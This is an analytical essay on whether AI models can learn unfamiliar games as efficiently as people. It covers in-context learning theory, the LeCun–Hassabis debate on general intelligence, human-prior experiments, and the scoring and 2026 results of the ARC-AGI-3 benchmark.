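Lin and colleagues ask whether training can give language models a general ability to learn from interaction, and answer that it can. Patel's position is more complicated. In December 2025, in *Why I'm moderately bearish in the short term*, he complained that companies were trying to "bake in" skills one at a time, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this would be pointless if the companies were close to a machine that learned as people do.

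On 13 November 2026 he announced that he had changed his mind. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best human experts in every field by 2030. One reason is mathematics, where models went from struggling to add four-digit numbers in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He thinks AI research is similar because researchers can measure whether a new training method works, and because persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields matter a lot. He also cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, probably mostly because of its use of AI.

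Patel argues that models can become excellent at AI research without being good general learners, and can then help invent systems that are. If he is right, training could eventually produce a general learner even if the sceptics are right about current models. But he did not conclude that today's models learn as people do. Eleven days later he said that GPT-6 was still a narrow intelligence, and that one of the main differences between people and current AI is how quickly people master new video games. His essay is therefore weak evidence about whether current training already teaches a general way of learning.

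A researcher can also expect AI to succeed at games long before it automates all work. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published later in November, Ege Erdil expected AI to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam by the following year. But his median date for the full automation of work was 2040.

### What a fixed prior can reach

The main objection follows from the formula for in-context learning, which multiplies a rule's prior probability by the evidence, so a rule that starts at zero stays at zero. A player who gave no probability to "the button moves the piece towards the block" would never arrive at it, however often the piece moved left. Xie and colleagues assume that the true rule is among those the model considers. A critic can therefore accept that training teaches machines to learn and still argue that they can learn only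 the kinds of thing their training prepared them for.

Rare rules can also be a problem, because real networks only approximate the ideal learner, which needed just a handful of presses to find a rule with a probability of one in a million. Li and Teng prove that the harm from a small imperfection can be proportional to one divided by the task's prior probability. Leaving aside constant factors, the ideal learner's total error on a one-in-a-million task is at most about 20 in their units, while an average imperfection of 0.01 can add 10,000. This is the worst case, and the average harm is small when tasks come up as often as they did in training. A system that does very well on average can therefore do badly on an unusual task, which fits AdA's trouble with tools.

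One reply is that networks don't always stick to the rules in their training. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) studied networks trained to infer a mathematical function from examples. With up to about 64 functions in training, a network behaved as if no others existed. With several thousand, it could learn new functions, which would be impossible for an ideal reasoner who believed only in the training functions. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found a similar transition as they made the training functions more varied. But the new functions were of the same general type as the old ones, so this is better evidence that networks can fill gaps in a familiar family of functions than that they can find a new family.

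The prior can also vary. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a network that infers a suitable prior from several related datasets. This makes the network more flexible, but the range of priors still comes from its training, so the objection applies to that range too.

A better reply is that a learner can write programs, so it doesn't need a list of complete rules and can build new ones from a few basic instructions. For example, a short program for "move towards the block" finds the block, compares its position with the piece's, and moves the piece one step closer. A learner could write this program without having seen the rule before. In principle, a general programming language can express any rule that a computer can follow, and some systems that play unfamiliar games write their world models as programs.

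A theoretical ideal for this kind of learner is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It gives every computable rule some prior probability, which roughly halves with each extra bit in the shortest program for the rule. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) tried to get networks closer to this ideal by training them on the output of randomly generated programs, with encouraging results. But no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that the ideal way of learning such a prior is also impossible to compute. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a critical chapter, argues that no learning method is truly universal.

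The practical difficulty is finding the right program. Suppose a language has ten instructions and a computer can test a million programs a second. Trying every program of 12 instructions would take less than two weeks, but trying every program of 20 would take about three million years. The learner therefore has to guess which programs are worth trying, and how well it guesses depends largely on its training.

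Experiments suggest that a network's guesses alone are often not enough. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) found that networks trained to write programs struggled when the solution needed a structure outside the range of their training, and recommended combining them with search. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026), networks that relied on in-context learning were perfect on familiar tasks but scored 0% on two tests outside their training distribution. A system that learned its own small programming language and searched for programs in it did generalise, but without its main search method it scored 10% and 0% on those tests. Some systems can also go beyond their first guesses by adjusting their weights or keeping notes during a task.

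Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, show what is missing from the reply. A model cannot directly select a task to which training gave no probability, but it may still be able to do the task if a plan divides it into familiar steps. Errors add up across the steps, and one weak step can spoil the result. The paper leaves open how the model would find the plan. In number scrabble, a language model can certainly write a program that replaces each number with its position in a magic square, but it is much less clear that a model that had never read about the trick would come up with it.

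Neither side has shown how varied training must be before a machine can learn most games that people can. The experiments whose training details are published mostly use small models and fairly similar tasks. It would help to know how much more search a model needs as games become less like those in its training. If it needed only a little more, the limits of its prior would matter much less in practice.

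## The view that human generality is limited too

Some researchers think people are specialists in the world they evolved and grew up in, and seem general mainly because they rarely think about tasks they could never learn. This challenges both earlier views, which measure machines against people as the model of a general learner. If these researchers are right, people may find a test easy mostly because it suits them.

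### LeCun's case

The best-known defender of this view is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and spent years as a leading AI researcher at Meta. In December 2025 he said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people's generality is an illusion, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. His main example was chess, which he said people "suck" at because their brains are too slow and have too little memory to look through many possible lines of play. Robots, however, still can't do things that any cat can.

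Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, make this argument at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They consider two reasons for calling people general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, walking and reasoning about space. They reply that this range is wide only by human standards. The second is that people can specialise in anything, from plumbing to medicine. They respond with the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player ever. He is about as good at chess as a person can get, yet it is not especially hard to write a program that plays much better, so they think he is good only in comparison with other people.

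They propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of human-level intelligence. Such a system could learn to beat people at anything people do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's proposal, but they reject his use of people as the benchmark. They also don't specify which tasks count as useful. Without that or a human benchmark, a given speed of learning is hard to interpret.

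The chess example also fits their measure badly. It shows a limit to how well people end up playing, but they measure how fast a learner improves. A person can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon and play passably after a few dozen games, while programs that teach themselves have needed vastly more games.

### No free lunch

In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, LeCun also argues from the "no free lunch" theorems that there can never be a completely general intelligence. Roughly, according to these theorems, no learning method is better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. David Wolpert and William Macready published a well-known version in 1997.

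A game with three buttons, each either safe or deadly, shows why. Suppose a player has pressed the first two and found both safe. Of the eight possible games, two fit what the player has seen, one where the third button is safe and one where it is deadly. If all eight games are equally likely, the first two presses don't help the player predict the third, and "expect more of the same" does no better than "expect a change". A player can do better than chance only by assuming that some games are more likely than others, and that assumption will hurt in games where it is wrong.

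The theorems apply to people as much as to machines, so people must succeed at learning because their assumptions happen to fit their world. Hardly anyone in this debate denies that, but inferring from it that people are narrow is harder.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people can represent only an "infinitesimal fraction" of all possible functions. This is true, but nearly all the others are too irregular for people or machines to learn from a few examples, and nobody has any use for them. For example, a screen with ten squares, each lit or dark, can show 1,024 pictures, so there are 2<sup>1024</sup> possible rules that label every picture a win or a loss. Listing a rule's labels takes 1,024 bits, and fewer than one in eight million of the rules can be described in 1,000 bits or less. Nearly all of them therefore have no description much shorter than the full list. Chess is better evidence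 that people are limited, because it has plenty of structure and machines exploit that structure better than people do.

### Hassabis's reply

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean doing well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but says the brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He describes both brains and AI foundation models as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. He grants that Carlsen may not play chess perfectly, but finds it amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

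Goldfeder and colleagues answer that, even if brains are approximate Turing machines, real people have limited time, memory and attention. That seems right. Being able to run any program also doesn't mean being able to find the right one. The Turing machine argument applies equally to an old laptop, which learns nothing until somebody gives it a suitable program.

The invention of chess is a better argument, because it suggests that people can go well beyond what evolution prepared them for. But it took many people several centuries, and it is evidence more about posing new problems than about learning a game someone else designed.

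Much of this exchange is about the word "general". Chollet had already called people general only relative to tasks within human experience, which LeCun and Hassabis could probably both accept. Neither man's view of people settles his view of machines. LeCun thinks that machines will eventually match people in every domain, but that language models need training for every situation they might encounter. Hassabis thinks people are extremely general, and Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he still said current AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence. Both were speaking before GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3.

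### Taking away the cues

If people learn games quickly because the games suit them, they should slow down when a game stops looking like the world they know. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) with a simple platform game. The player must climb ladders, avoid spikes and an angry pink creature, pick up a key and reach a door. The researchers made several versions with the same layout and the same shortest solution, and recruited 120 people online for each. They explained the controls and told players to finish quickly, but didn't tell them the goal.

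| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects look like plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background textures disguise platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects look misleading (the spikes and creature become ice cream and coins) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Platforms and ladders are disguised and no longer look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
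| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these kinds of visual information are hidden | 20 | 40 |

Turning the screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the average to about three minutes. So did reversing the arrow keys.

The cues helped people guess the goal as well as avoid danger. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players reached the key first. Many players gave up on the hardest version, even though the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, so the 20-minute average may understate its difficulty. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the game.

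To check whether the changes had simply made the screen harder for any player to process, the researchers tried similar changes on a smaller game with a reinforcement learner that had no knowledge of the world. Hiding what the objects were, where they were, or which surfaces would support the player made no significant difference to the learner. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network has a built-in tendency to treat similar patches of an image alike.

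Knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, the researchers showed 30 people a robot and a princess and hid rewards in the empty space around the two characters. The players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

Machines with useful knowledge have a similar weakness. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) applied the same method to a reinforcement learner that practises on its own past experiences, with a pretrained image-and-text model choosing the most important ones. Misleading or abstract graphics slowed its learning significantly, even though the rules of the game stayed the same.

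These results support LeCun's view up to a point. A large part of people's speed evidently comes from knowing what games and the world are usually like. But people still needed far fewer actions than the machine when they couldn't use much of that knowledge. In a smaller game, people took about 3,000 actions with ordinary graphics and 6,500 when the graphics no longer showed what things were or did. The reinforcement learner took about 4 million either way, which is about 600 times as many as people took with the altered graphics. However, people could still rely on some important assumptions, such as that distinct objects are worth investigating.

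### From Atari to theories of games

The usual evidence that people learn faster than machines comes from comparisons with reinforcement learners of the 2010s. *Human Learning in Atari*, a 2017 paper by Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, compared people with Double DQN, a strong reinforcement learner of the time. People spent at least 15 minutes playing one of four Atari games they had never played before. The researchers chose two games in which Double DQN eventually outscored people and two in which it didn't.

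In all four games, people needed only a few minutes to beat the scores the machine had reached after 46 and 115 hours of play. In three of the four, they reached the level of a professional tester within the 15 minutes. In Frostbite, the igloo-building game that Lake and colleagues had discussed, they also beat the score the machine had reached after 920 hours. Tsividis and colleagues call the comparison with the earlier scores unfair, because people already know how to see and the machine had to learn that too.

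They then changed what people knew about Frostbite. Reading the manual raised the average score in the first round from 356 to 1,848, and watching another player for a minute and a half raised it to 1,144. Blurring the birds, fish and other animals made no significant difference.

This last result seems to conflict with Dubey and colleagues' finding that people struggle when they can't tell what objects are, but the two studies altered their games in quite different ways. The blur left the ice, water and igloos recognisable, and players could still see the animals as distinct objects. Knowing about real birds is also little help in Frostbite, where a bird can push a person around, whereas knowing about keys and doors nearly reveals the goal of the platform game. Together, the studies suggest that general assumptions about objects nearly always help, while knowledge of particular things helps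 only when the designer has made them behave as they do in real life.

The same group later built a machine that starts with general assumptions of this kind. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, call it EMPA, for Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent. It treats a game as a theory with three parts: what kinds of object there are and how they move, what happens when two of them touch, and what ends the game. It learns roughly like this:

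1. Consider possible theories, and raise the probability of those that explain what has happened so far.
2. Look for kinds of object that have not yet touched each other, and plan a way to bring them together.
3. Use the most probable theory to simulate possible moves, and choose ones that lead towards a win or an informative collision.

With ten kinds of object there are more than 10<sup>37</sup> possible theories, but each collision rules out a great many of them.

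The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, with 20 people playing each game. Every object was a plain block of colour, so its look gave nothing away. They scored each player like this:

learning efficiency = (levels won ÷ levels in the game) × (levels won ÷ steps taken)

For example, winning all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 0.005, about 1,600 times as much as winning two of the five in 250,000 steps. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games and better than people's on about two-thirds of them. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

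However, EMPA had a lot of help. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture. It considered only 14 types of interaction, such as destroying or teleporting an object, and assumed that a game ends when the number of some kind of object falls to zero. Most importantly, the games use the same description language as its theories, so the right theory was nearly always among those it could consider. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work as well in environments that fit its assumptions less closely. EMPA is therefore good evidence that the right assumptions can account for human speed in games like these, but it does not show where a learner could get those assumptions.

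Both sets of machine scores show how reinforcement learners without prior knowledge compared with people in 2017 and 2021, so they are not a sound basis for judging current reasoning models.

### Reasoning models on the same kind of game

Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) made a more recent comparison in *Reason to Play*. They used records of 32 people playing games of the same family in a brain scanner, and gave 12 of these games to eight open-weight reasoning models from the Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek families. The models were given a text description of coloured objects and their positions, and general hints about how such games work. They also had access to a record of the game and their own earlier reasoning, but their weights did not change.

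When the models won a level, the distribution of steps to their first win was similar to people's. But people solved 75% of the levels, while the models solved between 11% and 65%.

Neither comparison is quite fair. The measure of speed presumably favors the models by leaving out their worst failures, since a level that a model never wins has no first-win time. The percentages are biased against the models, because people moved on after a minute whether or not they had solved a level, while a model had to win twice before it could go on. One hard level could therefore keep a model from reaching any of the later ones. The models were also far from the best available by the end of 2026.

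People vary in how well they learn new games, so they don't set a single standard for machines either. In *Language and Experience* (2025), the median person solved nine of ten new games within ten lives. But in one game that required systematically trying combinations of objects, a quarter of players learned about as efficiently as the researchers' model, while 40% failed to solve even two levels. A machine that matched the median on that game would do much better than some people but still be well behind others.

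### The water jars

People can also become rigid through practice, perhaps after only a few minutes. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins reported experiments in which people had to measure out a given amount of water using three jars. If jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, for example, they can get 100 by filling B, then pouring from it into A once and C twice (B − A − 2C). The following problems come from the version of the test in *Mind the Trap*, a study of mindfulness and rigid thinking.

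| A | B | C | Target | Result of B − A − 2C | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | B − A − 2C |
| 14 | 163 | 25 | 99 | 99 | B − A − 2C |
| 18 | 43 | 10 | 5 | 5 | B − A − 2C |
| 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C |
| 14 | 39 | 8 | 6 | 9 | A − C |

After several problems like the first three, people tend to use the same method on the fourth and miss that 23 − 3 is 20. They also take longer to solve problems like the fifth, where the method fails, or don't solve them at all. According to *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, people who think aloud during the task keep starting with the wrong jar even while looking for another solution.

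Using the familiar method on the fourth problem is fairly sensible, although Luchins's result is sometimes taken to show that people are irrational. The method has worked every time, and it works again with a little extra pouring. The fifth problem is more revealing, because there the habit prevents people from finding an easy answer. Even then, solvers don't have to represent the problem differently, since the jars and the permitted steps are the same. The experiment shows that practice can narrow the search within a problem space. Studies of human insight deal with the harder case, in which the space has to change.

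This kind of rigidity is a side effect of learning, so machines that learn may have it too. After winning a level, some of Botos and colleagues' models repeated exactly the same route on the next attempt, even when they had already written down a shorter one. People usually shortened their routes, with a median of 32 steps for a repeat win, compared with 45 to 88 for the models. The habit was weaker in the larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek ones, so it doesn't seem to be unavoidable in reasoning models.

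### What each side brings to a new game

A person starts a new game with childhood experience and the results of evolution, while a language model starts with its training. Which of them starts with more depends on what we count.

Large language models are trained on far more words than a person hears or reads. Someone who hears 15,000 words a day and reads another 15,000, which takes about an hour, takes in 11 million words a year, or about 220 million in 20 years. Meta said it trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion words. That is about 50,000 times the person's 20-year total. These figures are rough, and companies seldom publish how much text they used to train their leading models, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

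A child may take in more data than a language model if all sensory input is counted. LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* calculates that a four-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day would have received about 1.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes. At four bytes per token, that is about 28 times as much as Llama 3's training text. But the commentary also mentions estimates of the nerves' capacity that are ten times lower, and says that the real information content is probably orders of magnitude lower still, which could put the model ahead. The comparison also leaves out the images that many current models train on.

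Evolution's contribution is harder to measure. It draws on hundreds of millions of years of animals' successes and failures, but people inherit only what fits in a genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, which is at most 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. So whatever people inherit that helps them learn games must be compact, more like a set of good starting assumptions than a library of solutions.

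Psychologists call the most basic of these assumptions core knowledge. Dubey and colleagues cite evidence that infants expect objects to hold together and move as wholes by about two months, start grouping things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise particular objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. In their game, players also struggled most when they could not rely on the assumptions that appear earliest in life, but this covers only a handful of assumptions in one game, so the match could be a coincidence. Some of this knowledge also comes from experience. LeCun describes eight-month-olds in high chairs dropping one toy after another to see whether it falls. Infants choose these experiments themselves, whereas a model in pretraining cannot choose what to read next.

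We can't judge from totals like these who learns more efficiently, because most of what a person or a model has taken in is irrelevant to the game being played. A few megabytes about keys, doors and enemies could matter more than all the rest. Botos and colleagues admit that they cannot control for what their models already knew. When a model and a person need equally few moves, we can't tell how much of each one's success came from prior knowledge and how much from learning during the game.

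Changing which prior knowledge a player can use is more informative than adding up how much it has. Researchers could give current models and people the same altered versions of a game and measure how much each slows down. A model that did well with normal graphics but failed when keys looked like ice cream would be relying on familiar associations at least as heavily as people do, while one that hardly slowed down would be relying on them less.

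The view that people are specialists also needs tests that could count against it. Otherwise, its defenders can explain any human result by saying that the game did or didn't suit people. They would have to predict which games people will find hard. Good candidates are games in which objects affect each other at a distance, or in which objects that look the same behave differently. ARC-AGI-3 can't settle the matter alone, because it scores machines against the number of moves people took, which is possible only on levels that people can finish.

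## Whether machines learn unfamiliar games in as few moves as people

The fullest comparison between people and reasoning models comes from ARC-AGI-3, which counts the moves a player needs to finish each level of an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* traces this idea to Tsividis and colleagues' work on EMPA, the program that learned games by forming theories about them.

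### What the player sees and does

Each cell in the 64 by 64 grid has one of 16 colours. The grid changes after every action, sometimes through a short animation, then stays still until the player acts again, so quick reactions don't help. Games differ in which keys and other controls they use. The player is told which ones work but has to find out what they do.

In one game, vc33, the player adjusts the volume of several objects until they match set heights. Another, tu93, is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. The designers keep the games' longer names secret because a name could give away the goal.

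Every game has at least six levels. The first is meant to be easy enough to teach the basic controls without words. Later levels combine what the earlier ones taught, so a player who wins the first by luck is likely to get stuck soon afterwards.

### Making the games new

The ARC Prize Foundation set up its own studio to design the games. The designers could rely only on core knowledge, such as that objects persist and collide, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. They could not use letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". These restrictions are meant to rule out hints like the key and the door in Dubey and colleagues' platform game.

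Each game also had to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. As a practical test, the designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

This test is more lenient than it sounds, because two games could share most of their rules and still pass. Suppose each game needs a program of at least 100 lines, for a total of 200. The test flags the pair only if a single 100-line program solves both, in which case there is almost nothing new to learn in the second game. The test also compares the games only with each other. The designers apparently relied on their own judgement to keep them unlike the many existing games that a language model may have read about.

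Software then played the games at random, for up to a million moves, to check that luck alone would not win any level after the first more than once in 10,000 tries, the Foundation's limit. First levels can be easier, and a random player wins the first level of the game ls20 about once in 355 tries.

People tried 414 candidate games, and the final set has 135. Twenty-five are public and serve as a demonstration. Another 55 are "semi-private". ARC Prize uses these to test commercial models, so it has to send them to the companies' servers, and the companies have agreed not to keep the data. The remaining 55 are for an annual competition, and very few people have access to them.

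ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of how hard these sets are. According to the April paper, the private games are much harder than the public ones for both people and machines. But according to ARC Prize's testing policy as of November, the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. This matters because the models' official scores come from the semi-private games, while the detailed results for people come from the public ones.

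### How the score works

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). For each level that a machine finishes:

level score = (human baseline ÷ machine's moves)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The human baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the people who finished it when they first played the game. If an even number of people finished, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts. Because the ratio is squared, a machine that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level. A machine that doesn't finish the level gets zero.

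A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. This score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the machine finished. The overall score is the average across all games.

Here is an invented example. It has only five levels, to keep the sums short.

| Level (also its weight) | Human baseline | Machine's moves | Level score | Weight × score |
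|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 1.15 (2.25 without the maximum) | 3.45 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 60 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 8.26 and the weights add up to 15, so the machine scores 8.26 ÷ 15, or 55%. It could not have scored more than 10 ÷ 15, or 67%, without finishing the fifth level, however well it had played the first four. Finishing the fifth level in 60 moves would have raised its score to 88%.

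The maximum of 1.15 comes from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, as it stood in late November. The text of the April paper gives the same maximum, but the paper's formula applies the limit before squaring, which allows a level score of 1.32. Under that formula, the machine in the example would get 59% instead of 55%. The choice of formula makes less difference near the top of the scale, because no game score can exceed 100%.

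ARC Prize has also changed the baseline. At launch it was the number of moves taken by the second-best person on each level, and no level could score more than 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the current rules to 14 April. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the change. First, on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest move count impossible to reach, which mattered a lot when one very quick run set the baseline. Second, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one could not score 100%. ARC Prize says the new rules raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and machines.

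When testing leading models, ARC Prize ends the attempt if a model uses five times the human median number of moves on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible because a level finished that slowly would earn at most 4%. But ending the attempt also keeps the model from reaching later levels, where it might have done better.

### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported the scores at launch: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure means that, for every game, at least two of the ten or so people who tried it finished all the levels. The designers had to revise or drop any game that failed this test, so the 100% is a condition for including a game, not a finding about how well the average person plays.

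The players were members of the public who came to a test centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes. They received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. Each person had one attempt at a game, with a suggested limit of 20 minutes and a firm limit of 30. They got the same short instructions as the models, and nobody told them that the games were a test for AI. There were 486 participants according to the April paper, but 458 according to the later data release.

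ARC Prize has published 342 attempts at the 25 public games. People finished 145 of them, or 42%. The games varied a great deal:

| Game | Attempts | Finished every level |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 |
| vc33 | 10 | 6 |
| ar25 | 10 | 5 |
| ka59 | 10 | 3 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |

Individual players varied too. In ka59, three people finished all seven levels, one finished six and one finished five. The other five finished one level or none. Players varied less in ar25, where nine of the ten finished at least five of the eight levels.

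ARC Prize doesn't give an average score for people, but its data put an upper limit on it for some games. For the five games that exactly ten people tried, the release lists how far every player got. Under the current rules, the levels they left unfinished would limit their average score to 67%. The true figure must be lower, because many of those who finished a level took more moves than the baseline. These five games were also easier than most, as people finished 56% of attempts at them and 40% at the other twenty. In *momom2's shortform*, a forum post critical of the benchmark, momom2 estimated an average of 40% to 80% by reading values off the paper's graphs.

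On hard levels, the baseline comes from the few people who completed them. Only two of 14 people reached the end of bp35, so the baseline for its last level is the move count of whichever of the two took more moves. A machine that matches it has done as well as someone who got further than 12 other people.

However, these results probably understate what people could do if they kept trying. Half of unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, although players could have continued much longer. They had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each game they finished, so it made sense to give up on a hard game and try another.

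### From below 1% to 100%

The best model in the April paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18% that spring, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

momom2 called the contrast between 100% for people and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen a measure that would produce it. The complaint is partly right. The human figure describes what the more successful players managed between them, while the machine figure is an average with heavy penalties for extra moves. A model that finished every level in three times as many moves as the baseline would score only 11%.

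But the early models must have failed nearly all the levels after the first, rather than finishing every level slowly. In a six-level game, finishing just the first level as efficiently as people is worth 4.8%, so a model that did this in one game out of ten and finished nothing in the others would score about 0.5% overall. With so few levels finished, no reasonable scoring rule would have put the early models close to people.

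Scores rose quickly starting in July. ARC Prize then had one official test setup, essentially what it now calls the Standard harness, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes. Since September, ARC Prize has also reported results with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves a model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
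|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of the dates come from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which gives one score for each model without naming the harness. The scores for GPT-6 and Gemini 4 Argon match their Provider Adapter results, so the 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 presumably comes from that harness too. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reported the Standard harness results for the last three models in the table after ARC Prize released its annual results on 4 December.

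Scores should not be compared across the two columns. The 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and the 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra come from different setups, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. On the same setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in less than two months. OpenAI had already objected that the official setup held Sol back. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a much higher score when the model could keep its reasoning and condense its history.

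The harness also affects which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the Standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads under the other harness. ARC Prize bases each result on a single run, so a difference of a point or two means little. The 11-point gap between these two models under the Standard harness, though, is probably too large to be due to chance.

The squaring may also make the rise in July look steeper than the actual improvement, because a model that halves its number of moves can quadruple its score without finishing any more levels. However, Claude Opus 5 did finish more levels. It solved five games that no model had solved before, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

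Not all reasoning models can do this. In October and November, ARC Prize listed Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8%, Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.4% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 2.6%. Inkling 2 Small had scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous set of ARC puzzles. Being good at finding a rule from given examples is evidently not enough to learn a game by playing it.

### Fewer moves than people

GPT-6 Astra finished the games using about half as many moves per level as the median person who finished the same level. ARC Prize found that it used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average in the run that scored 98.6% with the Provider Adapter harness. In that run, the model beat the human baseline on 96% of levels.

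The preview competition in summer 2025 had given ARC Prize some reason to expect the opposite. The winner, which scored 12.58% on three hidden games, was a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen. It tried as many possibilities as it could in search of a win, rather than working out the goal of a game and planning how to reach it. According to ARC Prize, such methods still use far more moves than people do, but leading models no longer play this way.

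Astra's result is strong evidence that machines don't always need more experience of a new game than people do, but it doesn't show that Astra learns faster than the best people. The baseline is a median, and because the score for a level is capped at 1.15, RHAE can't distinguish a machine slightly better than the baseline from one far better. ARC Prize also worked out the fewest moves anyone took on each level when first playing a game. Comparing Astra with those figures would show how it does against the best human play on each level.

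Under the current rules, a score of 100% also doesn't require a machine to match or beat the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize says that is what it means. In a five-level game, a machine could take four times as many moves as people on the first level, use 10% fewer on each of the others, and still score 100%, because the extra credit on the later levels more than makes up for the first. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% therefore means that it finished every level of every game and was very efficient overall.

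A system can score below 100% and still match a typical person, because 100% represents a player who finishes every level at the baseline. Most attempts by people didn't get to the end of a game, and on the five games with complete lists of results, the average player could not have scored more than 67%. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, the less favourable one, so it may have done about as well as a typical person in the test centre. We can't be sure, because Astra's score is for the semi-private games, and ARC Prize hasn't published the same results for people on those.

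### Thinking that the score leaves out

Under ARC Prize's rules, RHAE counts only actions in the game, not reasoning steps or anything else that leaves the game unchanged. A model can therefore work through a plan, find a mistake and start again before making one move. By default it cannot run programs, but once it has worked out the game's rules, it can predict the results of many moves in its written reasoning before choosing one.

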